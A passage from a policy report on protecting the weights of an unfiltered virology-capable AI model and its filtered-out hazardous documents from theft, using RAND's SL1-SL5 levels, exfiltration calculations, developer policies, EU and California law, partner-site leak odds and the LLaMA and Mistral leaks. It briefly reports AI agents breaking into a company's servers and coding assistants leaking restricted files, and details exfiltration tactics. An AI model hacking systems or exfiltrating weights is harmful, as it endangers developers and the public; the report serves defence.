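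The argument is somewhat persuasive. If it is right, the most capable thieves would probably not steal the model to build a biological weapon, though they might steal it for other reasons.

One motive is commercial. RAND cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and that Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million, and a thief avoids that expense. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, points out that a thief can use stolen weights immediately, with no further research. An unfiltered specialist model built on a frontier model would also be good at programming, science and much else, but the filtered public model would have most of those general abilities too. A state that wanted to help its own AI industry would take whichever model was easier to reach, or both if they were on the same system. The specialist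 model therefore adds little to the commercial motive, but a commercial thief who took it would also get hazardous knowledge.

Intelligence value is a motive more specific to the specialist model. If biodefence teams rely on the model, a foreign service could use it to learn what those teams know about detecting and treating an engineered virus, and what they are likely to miss. A state worried about other countries' weapons might want the model for its own defence, or to find out how much it would help an enemy. A state could have these motives without intending to attack, but the theft would still give another party the weights.

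A state can also be much better at hacking than at biology, or the reverse. North Korea allegedly spends between $400 million and $800 million on cyber operations, according to figures RAND cites. A state with strong hackers and weak biologists would have both the means to steal the model and a use for it. It is hard to say from public evidence how many such states exist.

Criminals could steal the weights for money. They could sell copies, as the Shadow Brokers tried to do with the NSA's tools, or threaten to publish the weights unless the developer paid. A terrorist group that could not break into the developer might be able to buy the weights from someone who had.

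So the mismatch between ability and desire protects against a theft only if the thief is also the final user. It is more worrying if a capable thief takes the model for ordinary reasons, then sells it, shares it or guards it badly. The same could happen with a copy held by a state that never intended to use the model's virology knowledge.

### The documents that the filter removed

Filtering also creates a second target for thieves, a collection of hazardous documents already picked out from the billions in the training set. A developer that wants an unfiltered specialist model has to keep this collection at least until that model is trained, whereas it could delete the collection if it wanted only a filtered public model.

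The collection of removed documents may be worth a lot to an attacker, because the data needed to reverse a filter is likely to cost far more than the computing. A thief who has the documents can train an existing open-weight model on them or paste the relevant text into a prompt.

Training documents are much easier to copy than weights because they are smaller. The 305 million tokens in EleutherAI's fine-tuning test are about 1.2 gigabytes of plain text, at roughly four bytes per token. The weights of Reflection AI's Beam are about 501 gigabytes, some 400 times as much. With a limit on how much data can leave a system, a thief might be unable to copy the weights in any reasonable time but still be able to copy the documents in an afternoon.

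The collection has drawbacks for a thief. A cautious filter removes a lot of harmless text by mistake. In EleutherAI's more specialised training phase, the second check cleared almost half of the documents the first had flagged. Much of the material is also on the public internet, so its value lies mainly in the sorting, unless the developer has added unpublished laboratory results or bought databases that outsiders can't get. Expert notes written for the specialist model would be the most valuable part, and probably the smallest.

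Neither RAND report describes how to protect such a collection. The 2024 report does not cover training data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, and exclude raw datasets. They do include new methods of cleaning and selecting data, so their definition would cover the filter's design but not the documents it removed.

The filter's design deserves its own protection because someone could use the filter to find hazardous documents and read them. The developer's recipe for adding the material back efficiently also needs protection, and an employee might be able to explain it in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 vectors for stealing insights, 38 of which also appear in the earlier work on weights. The six new ones include former employees, people who draw out secrets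 in casual talk, and someone looking over a researcher's shoulder. The experts considered human intelligence gathering the most serious threat. They also judged that even amateurs could exploit some vectors, including exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these depend mostly on the defender's mistakes.

A stolen recipe is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief still needs data, computing power and people who can follow it. But a developer can't lock away what its staff remember of the recipe, whereas it can confine the weights to a few secure servers and move the removed documents to offline storage once training is over.

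### Attackers who use AI

RAND gathered its experts' scores before today's models existed. It marked seven vectors as likely to change very quickly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks. AI systems have since become capable hackers, as the test of Claude Opus 5.5 showed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of a real company, Hugging Face.

RAND defines its classes partly by labour, with ten professionals working for several months at OC3 and a hundred people working for a year at OC4. If AI agents can do some of that work, a smaller group can run a larger operation, and the budget for each class overstates what an attack costs. Groups in OC2 and the lower part of OC3 probably have the most to gain, because they have some skill but few people. Agents would make them better at finding software flaws, writing convincing messages in an employee's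 own language and searching a network for stray copies.

AI helps less with the attacks that only states can carry out. Most of the nine vectors on that list involve buildings, hardware, hiring or pressure on an organisation. A hacking model can't physically enter a building or spend years as a trusted employee, although it may help a false candidate through a remote interview. Cheap hacking models are therefore likely to increase the number of attackers who can reach an ordinary company's network, while states and insiders are likely to remain the main threat to the best-defended developers. RAND's scores do not test this, and nobody has published new scores for weight theft that take current models into account.

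The developer's own AI tools can also be a weak point. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants with broad access to a company's files may reveal restricted information to staff who don't have permission to see it. An insider might be able to get this information by asking the assistant, without breaking into any system.

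## How strong must the security be, and how strong is it now?

The security an unfiltered specialist model needs depends on which thieves its developer wants to stop. Each of RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) describes a class of attacker and the protection needed against it. For a language model with valuable biological knowledge, SL3 looks like the minimum and SL4 a sensible goal. Most developers have published too little for outsiders to tell whether they meet either.

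### From SL1 to SL5

RAND matched each level to the attacker class of the same number. It generally put a protective measure in the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack the measure guards against, then revised the lists with its experts. Every level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of defence | Suggested limit on output |
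|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None specified | None specified |
| SL2 | Individual professionals and opportunistic groups | None specified | None specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders | 2 | For researchers running their own code, for example under 1% of the size of the weights a year |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | 4 | For all connections together, for example 5% of the size of the weights a year |
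| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 | 50 GB a month from an isolated network |

A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even after every other layer had failed.

A company meets much of SL1 by using a modern cloud provider and sensible settings. The data centres have guards, staff log in with more than a password, and the system records who opens sensitive files. RAND considers this enough to stop only the most trivial attackers.

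SL2 is mostly good industry practice, applied without gaps. The company keeps the weights on servers and off staff laptops. It searches its network for stray copies and has outside specialists try to break in before it considers the system secure. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

At SL3, the defenders assume that the attacker is an employee or has already got into the network. They keep the weights in a few central places, where researchers can't make extra copies for themselves. Even authorised staff can't read the weights directly and have to work through a restricted interface. RAND describes three kinds:

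- The security team approves a small set of functions, such as sending in text and getting text back.
- Researchers run any code they like, but on a machine that lets out very little data.
- Researchers work freely on an isolated computer, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device.

The restrictions have to be tight because harmless-looking code can leak a model. A function that returns a single weight reveals almost nothing when run once, but someone who runs it for every weight gets the entire file. Deliberately making a full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive.

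SL3 also introduces an insider-threat programme. The company checks the background of every employee and, every six months, screens those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It also trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking information out. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest.

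SL4 is meant to stop intelligence agencies that may know of software flaws nobody else has found, so the defenders don't rely on software at the most important points. The weights sit in a protected area that connects to the outside only through simple, special-purpose hardware, which can't run arbitrary programs. Hardware such as low-capacity cables also limits how fast data can leave. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. Changes to the code that handles the weights wait at least 24 hours, so that several people have a chance to spot and block a malicious one. RAND expects a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of them with direct experience of state hacking operations.

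At SL5, a developer trains the model and does much of its research on a network with no outside connection. Armed guards protect the site, nobody works with the system alone, and senior staff get personal protection that makes them harder to threaten. RAND proposes answering users' queries with a sealed device based on the hardware that protects the internet's most sensitive encryption keys. The device would store the weights and run the model but have no way to output the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and judged that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible".

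### Which level fits an unfiltered specialist model?

SL2 would be too weak for a model that terrorists or criminals specifically want. It protects against moderate or untargeted efforts, but a group that has heard about an unfiltered virology model may spend months trying to steal it. SL2 also doesn't protect against employees who take bribes or leak the model on principle. SL3 is the first level that covers both threats, and a developer should have it in place before training begins because partly trained weights already contain some of the hazardous material.

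The case for SL4 depends on what a state might do with the model after stealing it. Most intelligence agencies have little use for a virology adviser, but an agency that takes the model for commercial or defensive reasons could still lose control of it. Leading states can also run so many operations that even a small failure rate in the defenses matters. If a system stops 98% of standard state operations and 20 such operations target it over several years, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.98²⁰), assuming the outcomes are independent.

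SL5 is harder to justify on biological grounds alone, because the few states that can mount a top-priority operation mostly have scientists of their own, and each runs only a handful of these operations a year. A developer might still need SL5 for other reasons, such as protecting a model that can automate AI research. In that case, the developer should keep the specialist model behind the same defences, especially if both were built from the same base model.

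Some of the costs of SL4 fall with the number of users, which partly answers the objection that it is too expensive for a product with a few hundred. A small programme needs fewer staff with access, sends out less data and can tolerate slower service. But the guards, special hardware and security team cost much the same however many people use the model, so a company that already protects a large public model would find SL4 easier to afford than a specialist start-up would.

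The right level also depends on what a thief could get elsewhere. Public data can restore what filtering removed from protein and genome models at low cost, so SL4 would add little protection for an unfiltered version trained on the same data. SL2 may be enough for that version, unless the developer has added unpublished measurements to its training data. SL3 or SL4 makes sense for a language model that contains much more knowledge of hazardous biology than any open-weight model. The developer could relax the protection once an open-weight model matched it in that area.

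### How many people should have access?

RAND's 32 experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. On SL3, some wanted slightly more protection and others slightly less. They disagreed much more about stopping states. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

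Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a developer can't secure a model without cutting that number drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND's SL3 list allows up to 100 people to run their own code behind an output limit, up to 50 to work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 to make copies.

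These numbers may partly resolve the dispute. An employee who can only send queries is much less dangerous than one who can copy the file, so counting everyone with any access overstates the problem. RAND also says that better interfaces can ease much of the conflict between security and productivity. The stricter numbers should be easier to meet for a specialist model, since its developer has little reason to let hundreds of researchers experiment on it. But the members of a very small team are obvious targets for bribery and threats, which makes it more important to require approval from several people for any full copy.

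The experts also had what RAND calls a "heated debate" about limiting how much data can leave a system that holds the weights. Supporters thought a limit would be extremely useful for preventing theft and would barely affect legitimate work. Critics thought it would fail to stop thieves and would severely disrupt that work. Both sides could be right about different models, because a limit's effect depends on the size of the weights file and on how much output users need.

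### What an output limit does for a small model

The time to copy a model is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 14 GB, or 112 billion bits. At 10 megabits a second, copying it takes 11,200 seconds, or about three hours. A model of 1 terabyte (TB) takes about nine days at the same speed.

The table extends the calculation to a slower connection and to the SL5 allowance of 50 GB a month. It also covers smaller versions of the models and the 305 million tokens of hazardous documents from EleutherAI's experiments.

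| What the thief copies | Size | At 10 megabits a second | At 1.6 megabits a second | With 50 GB a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents | 1.2 GB | 16 minutes | 1.7 hours | 2% of one month's allowance |
| 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 3.5 GB | 47 minutes | 5 hours | 7% of one month's allowance |
| 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits | 14 GB | 3 hours | 19 hours | 28% of one month's allowance |
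| Reflection AI's Beam at 4 bits | 251 GB | 2.3 days | 15 days | 5 months |
| Large model | 1 TB | 9 days | 58 days | 20 months |

RAND's analysis assumes that frontier models have weights that reach terabytes and will keep growing. Stealing files that large takes long enough to give the defender time to notice, but many specialist biology models are smaller. At either speed, a thief could copy the 7-billion-parameter model in less than a day. Even under the SL5 allowance, a thief could take three complete copies every month. RAND acknowledges that limiting output may stop working if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities.

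A thief may also not need to copy all of the large model. RAND recommends assuming that a thief will copy only 4 bits of each weight, because models still work reasonably well at that precision. Many large models are also divided into parts that specialise in different inputs, and a thief might get dangerous abilities from perhaps a quarter of the weights. RAND advises treating a model as at least ten times smaller than it is. For the 1 TB model that means 100 GB, which would take 22 hours to copy at 10 megabits a second and about six days at 1.6 megabits a second.

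A specialist model can have a similar weakness if its developer adds the hazardous knowledge to a public base model. For example, if the developer publishes the filtered model's weights and puts the virology knowledge in an extra module 1% as large, a thief can download the filtered model and needs to steal only the module. For a 1 TB model, the module would be 10 GB, which takes a little over two hours to copy at 10 megabits a second.

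A developer could set the limit much lower. One of RAND's examples for SL3 allows 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, the 1 TB model would take about 285 years to copy and the 14 GB model four years. The compressed version of the small model would take one year, and the model may stay valuable for longer than that.

A limit this low restricts legitimate users too. RAND's example for SL4 caps the data sent out in a year at 5% of the size of the weights, which is 700 MB for a 14 GB model. At about four bytes per token, that allows roughly 480 answers of 1,000 tokens a day across all users. This might be enough for a few dozen vetted virologists, but not for a service with thousands of professional users. The same rule would allow the 1 TB model about 34,000 such answers a day.

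Models that work with proteins or genomes may need to output more data than a chatbot does. Researchers often run them on thousands of sequences and want the detailed numerical results, which take up much more space than a written answer. The developer could do more of the analysis inside the protected system and release only a summary. That would reduce the output but make the model less flexible for its intended users.

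An output limit only delays the theft, which is useful if someone discovers the intruder before the copy is complete. Fifty-eight days may be long enough to catch a criminal who sets off an alarm in the first week, but not an intelligence agency that stays hidden for years. A developer with a small model should therefore rely less on output limits and more on preventing access to the file. The restricted interfaces at SL3 and the sealed device that RAND proposes for SL5 would both help prevent access, whatever the size of the model.

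### The SL5 draft standard of 2026

The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into a standard that developers could implement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes more than 50 participants, including AI developers, chip providers, data-centre operators and national security leaders. The group published a first draft, version 0.1, in March 2026. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues say they want frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

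The draft assumes an attacker who matches OC5, RAND's top class, and has skills years ahead of public knowledge. It is mainly about protecting models that could automate AI research, which several states might badly want. A virology model would rarely be worth an attack on that scale, though the draft lets each organisation decide which models to protect.

The design has two layers. The outer layer is a network with no connection to the outside world, where staff and AI systems do research. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which hold the protected weights and the machines that use them. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, so researchers can't write and try out programs there. Each enclave occupies a single building. To move more data out than the bandwidth limit allows, staff have to carry it on encrypted physical media.

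That last rule could be a serious problem for a frontier developer that spreads training over several data centres, and Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question. The problem would not usually arise for a small specialist model, because one building can hold all the machines needed to train it.

The draft describes the bandwidth limit as the last barrier if everything else fails, and calls for hardware to enforce it. But it assumes that the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. Where that isn't true, the draft requires other controls but doesn't specify which would be enough. It also sets no figure for the limit, so each organisation would have to work one out from the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

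The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At the top two levels, the company also interviews the employee and people who know them. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

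Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough. A private company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, so they ask whether SL5 will need official help or new legal powers. In *Security* (2025), a talk about data centres and model weights, Thiergart raised two problems with government clearances: the US process is too slow for the AI industry, and many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens. Biosecurity has a similar difficulty, because many of its experts work at universities and institutes in different countries.

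The hardware isn't ready either. The draft calls for AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer or physically tampers with the chip. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of the protection depends on the computer's main processor, and vendors generally don't claim that their commercial products withstand physical attacks. Chip makers need years to add such features, so developers would have to request them years in advance. It is also unclear whether long-distance connections can be secured against a leading state, and whether a company's certification of its own buildings is reliable.

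The draft gives developers a list of measures to start on, but it doesn't overturn RAND's judgement that SL5 was out of reach in 2024. It covers only the measures that take longest to prepare, and several of them depend on hardware or government help that doesn't yet exist. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND's lead author, Nevo, has since called for a national effort to reach SL5 with government involvement, and warned that AI will make attackers with fewer resources more dangerous.

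The draft standard would make it hard to offer a specialist model to outside professionals, because its network has no public connection and supports only development and internal use. A university virologist could not log in from their own laboratory. They would have to visit a site built to the standard, or the developer would need something like RAND's sealed device to serve users safely. Thiergart herself asked in 2025 whether a developer could keep running models for users at SL5. For hosted-only access, SL4 may therefore be the highest level a developer can realistically aim for in the next few years.

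### What developers say about their own security

In her 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. A few of the most advanced might have begun on SL4, while some were much further behind. This was an informed guess based on her own contact with the companies, and it is now more than a year old. She also mentioned that weights sometimes still ended up on researchers' laptops, which RAND rules out at SL2, so her estimate may be too high for at least some companies.

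Anthropic has published more about its security than most AI developers. It uses its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL), whose numbers resemble RAND's but don't match them exactly. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company introduced its ASL-3 standard with Claude Opus 4. One part of the standard makes models harder to misuse, and another makes their weights harder to steal.

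When it announced ASL-3 in May 2025, Anthropic said it had implemented more than 100 security controls, mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers. The controls included two-person approval for access to the model weights and early limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Anthropic said it expected to lower those limits until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed.

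However, Anthropic's policy at the time excluded from the ASL-3 standard both state programmes that specifically targeted the company and employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so meeting ASL-3 in 2025 didn't mean meeting SL3. The difference matters for an unfiltered specialist model because a terrorist group without hackers of its own may find it easiest to get the weights through an employee with such access.

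Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, reorganised the company's policy around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for its own safety work, and regular risk reports. According to *responsible scaling policy v3*, an unofficial copy of the company's announcement, Anthropic said it might be unable to meet the requirements of its higher safety levels alone, and cited RAND's finding that strong protection against states would need help from the national security community.

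Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps this structure and covers the safety levels in an appendix. It provides for external review of the risk reports. Since an April update, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request a review and must approve the reviewers. External review could give outsiders a better view of the company's security. However, the policy allows redactions, and a developer has good reason not to publish the details of its defences.

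Google DeepMind refers directly to RAND's levels. In 2025 its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security roughly equal to SL2 for a model that could significantly help a poorly resourced group cause mass casualties with a biological or similar weapon. It recommended SL3 or SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. These recommendations apply when a model reaches the given capability, and they don't show what level of security the company has achieved.

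The SL2 recommendation is lower than the level argued for here. It may be enough for a public model that others will soon match. It is harder to justify for a model whose hazardous knowledge the developer has kept from everyone else, especially as SL2 does not cover threats from insiders.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models that the company rates "High" in biology. It lists kinds of measures, such as several layers of defence, tight access control and regular audits, but doesn't translate them into RAND's levels, so outsiders can't easily compare OpenAI's requirements with Google DeepMind's.

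Independent evidence is still the biggest gap. No public audit appears to place any leading developer on RAND's scale, and none of these documents describes how a developer protects a separate unfiltered model. A developer that wanted to offer such a model could hire outside specialists to attempt a theft, as RAND recommends from SL2 upwards, and publish at least which class of attacker the specialists imitated and whether they succeeded.

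### What the law requires, and who falls outside it

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure, but it largely leaves the level of security to the developer. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

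Signatories must define a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The code lists measures such as encrypting the weights, restricting access to them and testing the defences, but companies may use alternatives that achieve the same aims. These provisions resemble parts of SL3, but the code doesn't require companies to reach any of RAND's levels or to withstand a state.

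The code also exempts signatories from the security commitment for any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. An unfiltered specialist model might be weaker than the best open-weight models at mathematics and programming but know much more virology. Exempting such a model would defeat the commitment's purpose, because the virology knowledge is what needs protecting.

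California takes a lighter approach. Since January 2026, its law on frontier AI has required the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering, and to follow what they publish. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security.

Smaller biological models probably fall outside both laws. The largest version of Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters, took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a fifth of the EU threshold. It is also doubtful whether a model that produces only DNA sequences counts as general-purpose. The laws therefore apply mainly to companies that already invest heavily in security, rather than to university groups or start-ups that train unfiltered biology models.

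Little is publicly known about how small developers protect their weights. Many academic developers publish them, as Evo 2's did. A group that wanted to keep an unfiltered model private would find even SL3 demanding. RAND's list calls for a security team of at least two dozen people, which is more than many laboratories employ. Renting machines from a cloud provider would help with physical security, but RAND doubts that standard cloud services can meet SL4. A small developer whose model needs this much protection would probably have to leave the weights with a larger organisation and depend on its staff and security.

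## What does sending the weights to outside institutions cost in security?

If the developer of an unfiltered specialist model sends the weights to a university, hospital, government laboratory or security firm, that institution becomes a partner site. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a mistake at a partner site can expose the model as completely as a mistake at the developer.

### What the partner brings with it

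RAND considers five environments in which a developer may have to protect a model. In four of them, including training and the public-facing service, the developer runs the model itself. In the fifth, on-premises deployment, a separate organisation runs it with its own administrators, backups and suppliers, and under its own government.

Administrators can usually read any file on the machines they manage. RAND is particularly concerned about "break glass" access, which lets certain people bypass normal controls in an emergency or for legal reasons. Some of these people work in departments with little technical knowledge, which makes them easier targets.

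Many institutions back up their servers automatically, which creates copies of the weights that nobody planned, and a researcher who fine-tunes the model may save a complete new version each time. RAND gives examples from other fields in which thieves took data from a less secure copy, so the protection around the original made no difference. In one, a thief stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop, which held personal data about 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. In another, attackers found Uber's user data in backups outside the main system.

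Each partner also has suppliers, and attackers can get in through them. The criminals who stole customer data from the American retailer Target first broke into a heating and air-conditioning contractor, then used its access to get into Target's network. At SL3, RAND expects any supplier that could reach the weights to be as secure as the organisation it serves. A developer with 20 partners would have to check 20 sets of contractors, most of whom it has never dealt with.

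A partner in another country is subject to that country's courts and intelligence services, so each country a developer sends the weights to adds another government, besides its own, that might obtain them.

The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. A partner could run the monitors that Redwood Research proposed, but the partner's administrators could switch them off. The contract can require the partner to delete the weights when the project ends, but the developer can't confirm that every copy is gone.

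### Twenty sites at two per cent

Suppose each of 20 partner sites has a 2% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, and the leaks are independent. The chance that no site leaks is 0.98²⁰, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. For n sites that each have a yearly chance p of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table shows how the yearly chance of at least one leak depends on the inputs, which are illustrative because nobody has measured p for this kind of model.

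| Partner sites | If p is 0.5% | If p is 2% | If p is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 2% | 10% | 23% |
| 20 | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 50 | 22% | 64% | 92% |

If the developer's own copy also has a 2% chance of leaking each year, adding the 20 partners raises the total risk from 2% to about 35% a year. Over five years, the partners alone would have an 87% chance of at least one leak. To keep their combined risk at 5% a year, each partner would have to cut its own from 2% to about 0.26%.

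Real partners won't all be equally careful. Suppose 19 sites each have a 1% chance of leaking the weights and one has a 20% chance. The average is still about 2%, and the chance of at least one leak is 34%. Halving the risk at all 19 safer sites lowers that chance to 27%, while dropping the riskiest one lowers it to 17%. A developer with limited time should spend it on finding the weakest partner and be willing to turn that partner away.

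Leaks may also have a common cause, such as a flaw in software that every site uses. If each site's chance of a leak stays at 2%, a common cause makes a leak somewhere less likely, because failures tend to happen together. For example, if half of each site's risk comes from one shared flaw, the chance of at least one leak falls from 33% to about 19%. But several sites may then lose their copies at once, and attackers have more reason to look for a flaw that works at 20 sites. If the shared software instead adds a 5% yearly risk on top of the original 2% at each site, the chance of at least one leak rises to 37%.

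The formula works best for accidents and insiders, because each new site adds staff and chances for mistakes. A determined outsider will target the weakest site if it can tell which one that is. If one capable group tries each year, with a 5% chance of success against the developer and a 30% chance against the weakest partner, it will choose that partner. The yearly risk from that group is then 30%, whether there are two partners or 50.

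### LLaMA leaked in about a week

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. At the time, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI let outsiders use their newest models only through websites and programming interfaces. Meta instead let approved researchers download the weights under a noncommercial research licence. It said it would decide case by case on applications from academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories around the world.

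Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that a torrent of the model appeared on the message board 4chan on 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests for access. A torrent lets people download a file from one another's computers, so no single website has to host it. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that the link spread quickly and that someone asked for it to be added to Meta's research page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

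A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left in the files a personal identifier meant for tracing leaks, and that Meta did not appear to have acted on it in the first few days.

On 20 March, 17 days after the leak, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about the repository llama-dl. GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories because Meta's agent believed that all or most of the copies infringed in the same way. In *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face staff member posting as osanseviero said that Meta had asked for a page there to be removed too.

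In June, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta "should have known" the model would spread widely. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what safeguards it had to stop them from passing the weights on. They also asked whether Meta had considered hosted access, in which researchers run the model in a restricted environment on Meta's machines. A developer of an unfiltered specialist model would need good answers to all of these questions before sending the weights to anyone.

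The LLaMA leak put researchers who followed Meta's rules at a disadvantage to those who ignored them. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that bad actors would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers kept to the rules. Stanford researchers, for example, built a variant called Alpaca but withheld its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that the model was "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it.

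Meta soon stopped trying to restrict this line of models. In July 2023 it released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially, because it thought the benefits of open release outweighed the risks. A developer that has filtered virology out of its public model can't respond to a leak in the same way without defeating the purpose of the filtering.

### Mistral's "over-enthusiastic" customer

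The French company Mistral gave an early model to a few customers so that it could start working with them quickly. In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. The Decoder reports that a link to the files appeared on 4chan the same day. Some people who tested the model suspected that it came from Mistral.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this within days. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked an old model. Mistral had built it by retraining Meta's Llama 2. Mensch suggested that the uploader might consider crediting the company, but did not demand that they take the files down.

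The leaked copy was quantised, or compressed to fewer bits per weight. It still matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published, in most early tests, and it beat every model except GPT-4 on one benchmark, according to The Decoder. At 4 bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 35 GB, which fits on a cheap USB stick.

It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that could identify its source. Mensch didn't say whether Mistral had used the mark to find the customer. Marking each partner's copy differently might deter an employee who expects to keep their job, and it would let the developer identify which partner to cut off. It would do little to deter an outside thief, who has no reason to care which partner gets the blame.

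RAND published its security levels a few months after the Mistral leak, so neither company could have built its access scheme around them. Models have grown since then, but not enough to prevent this kind of spread. The four LLaMA models together take up about 236 GB at 16 bits per weight, slightly less than Reflection AI's Beam at 4 bits.

The two leaks aren't enough to estimate p, because nobody outside Meta knows how many people had LLaMA, and companies don't announce the private copies that never leak. A virologist who receives a hazardous model should also be more careful than a researcher who receives an ordinary chatbot, because the harm from a leak is easier to see. But neither leak required a sophisticated attack, and Mistral's came from a single employee of one customer.

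### What SL3 would demand of a partner

A developer could require each partner to meet SL3. For most universities and hospitals, this would mean building something close to a separate institution.

RAND's list for SL3 calls for a security team of two dozen people or 5% of the organisation's headcount, whichever is larger. A hospital with 10,000 employees would need 500, or 24 if it set up a small independent unit to hold the model. At an assumed $150,000 each per year, those 24 would cost $3.6 million a year. That is about 13 times the cost of computing, since renting the eight H100 chips needed to run a model like Beam around the clock costs about $280,000 a year at the earlier rate of $4 an hour per chip. Twenty partners with units like this would need 480 security staff, at $72 million a year.

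Partners could cut the cost by sharing a security team or letting the developer monitor their systems remotely. In either case, an intruder who compromised the team doing this work would have a way into every site.

SL3 also requires the building to have at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the machines, with frequent sweeps for intruders (RAND suggests hourly) and regular searches for hidden devices. The machines can't also run less sensitive work or serve other organisations. Hospitals are open to visitors, and university computing clusters often serve hundreds of unrelated projects, so few existing server rooms would qualify.

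Outside institutions may also struggle to update their software quickly enough. RAND expects SL3 organisations to install critical updates on production systems within seven days. When WannaCry hit hospitals in England, Microsoft's fix had been available for about two months. Hospitals often have good reasons to delay updates, which may interfere with medical equipment, but a machine that holds the weights needs them without delay.

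An isolated machine avoids some of these problems, but isolation is hard to maintain. One of RAND's experts said that classified networks meant to be cut off from the internet still connect to it by accident about 300 times a year. A laboratory that disconnects a server and keeps it in a locked room probably won't isolate it any better than the people who run those networks.

SL3 also removes much of the freedom that makes a local copy attractive. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, don't satisfy the SL3 rules because they give the user full access to the weights. Researchers could still use these tools on an isolated computer in a controlled room, but they couldn't take the model back to their own workstations. A partner that only wants to ask the model questions would face these restrictions for something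 a hosted service could provide.

RAND's limits on the number of people with access also become harder to keep. At SL3, RAND allows at most 20 people to have permission to make copies. If each of 20 sites gave permission to that many, 400 people could copy the model. A sensible contract would bar partners from making copies and require them to ask the developer for a replacement if a disk failed.

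SL4 is stricter still because it never allows third parties access to the weights. A partner with an ordinary copy therefore can't meet SL4, however much it spends. At SL5, RAND expects on-premises deployments to use the sealed device it has proposed.

### How institutions look after dangerous material now

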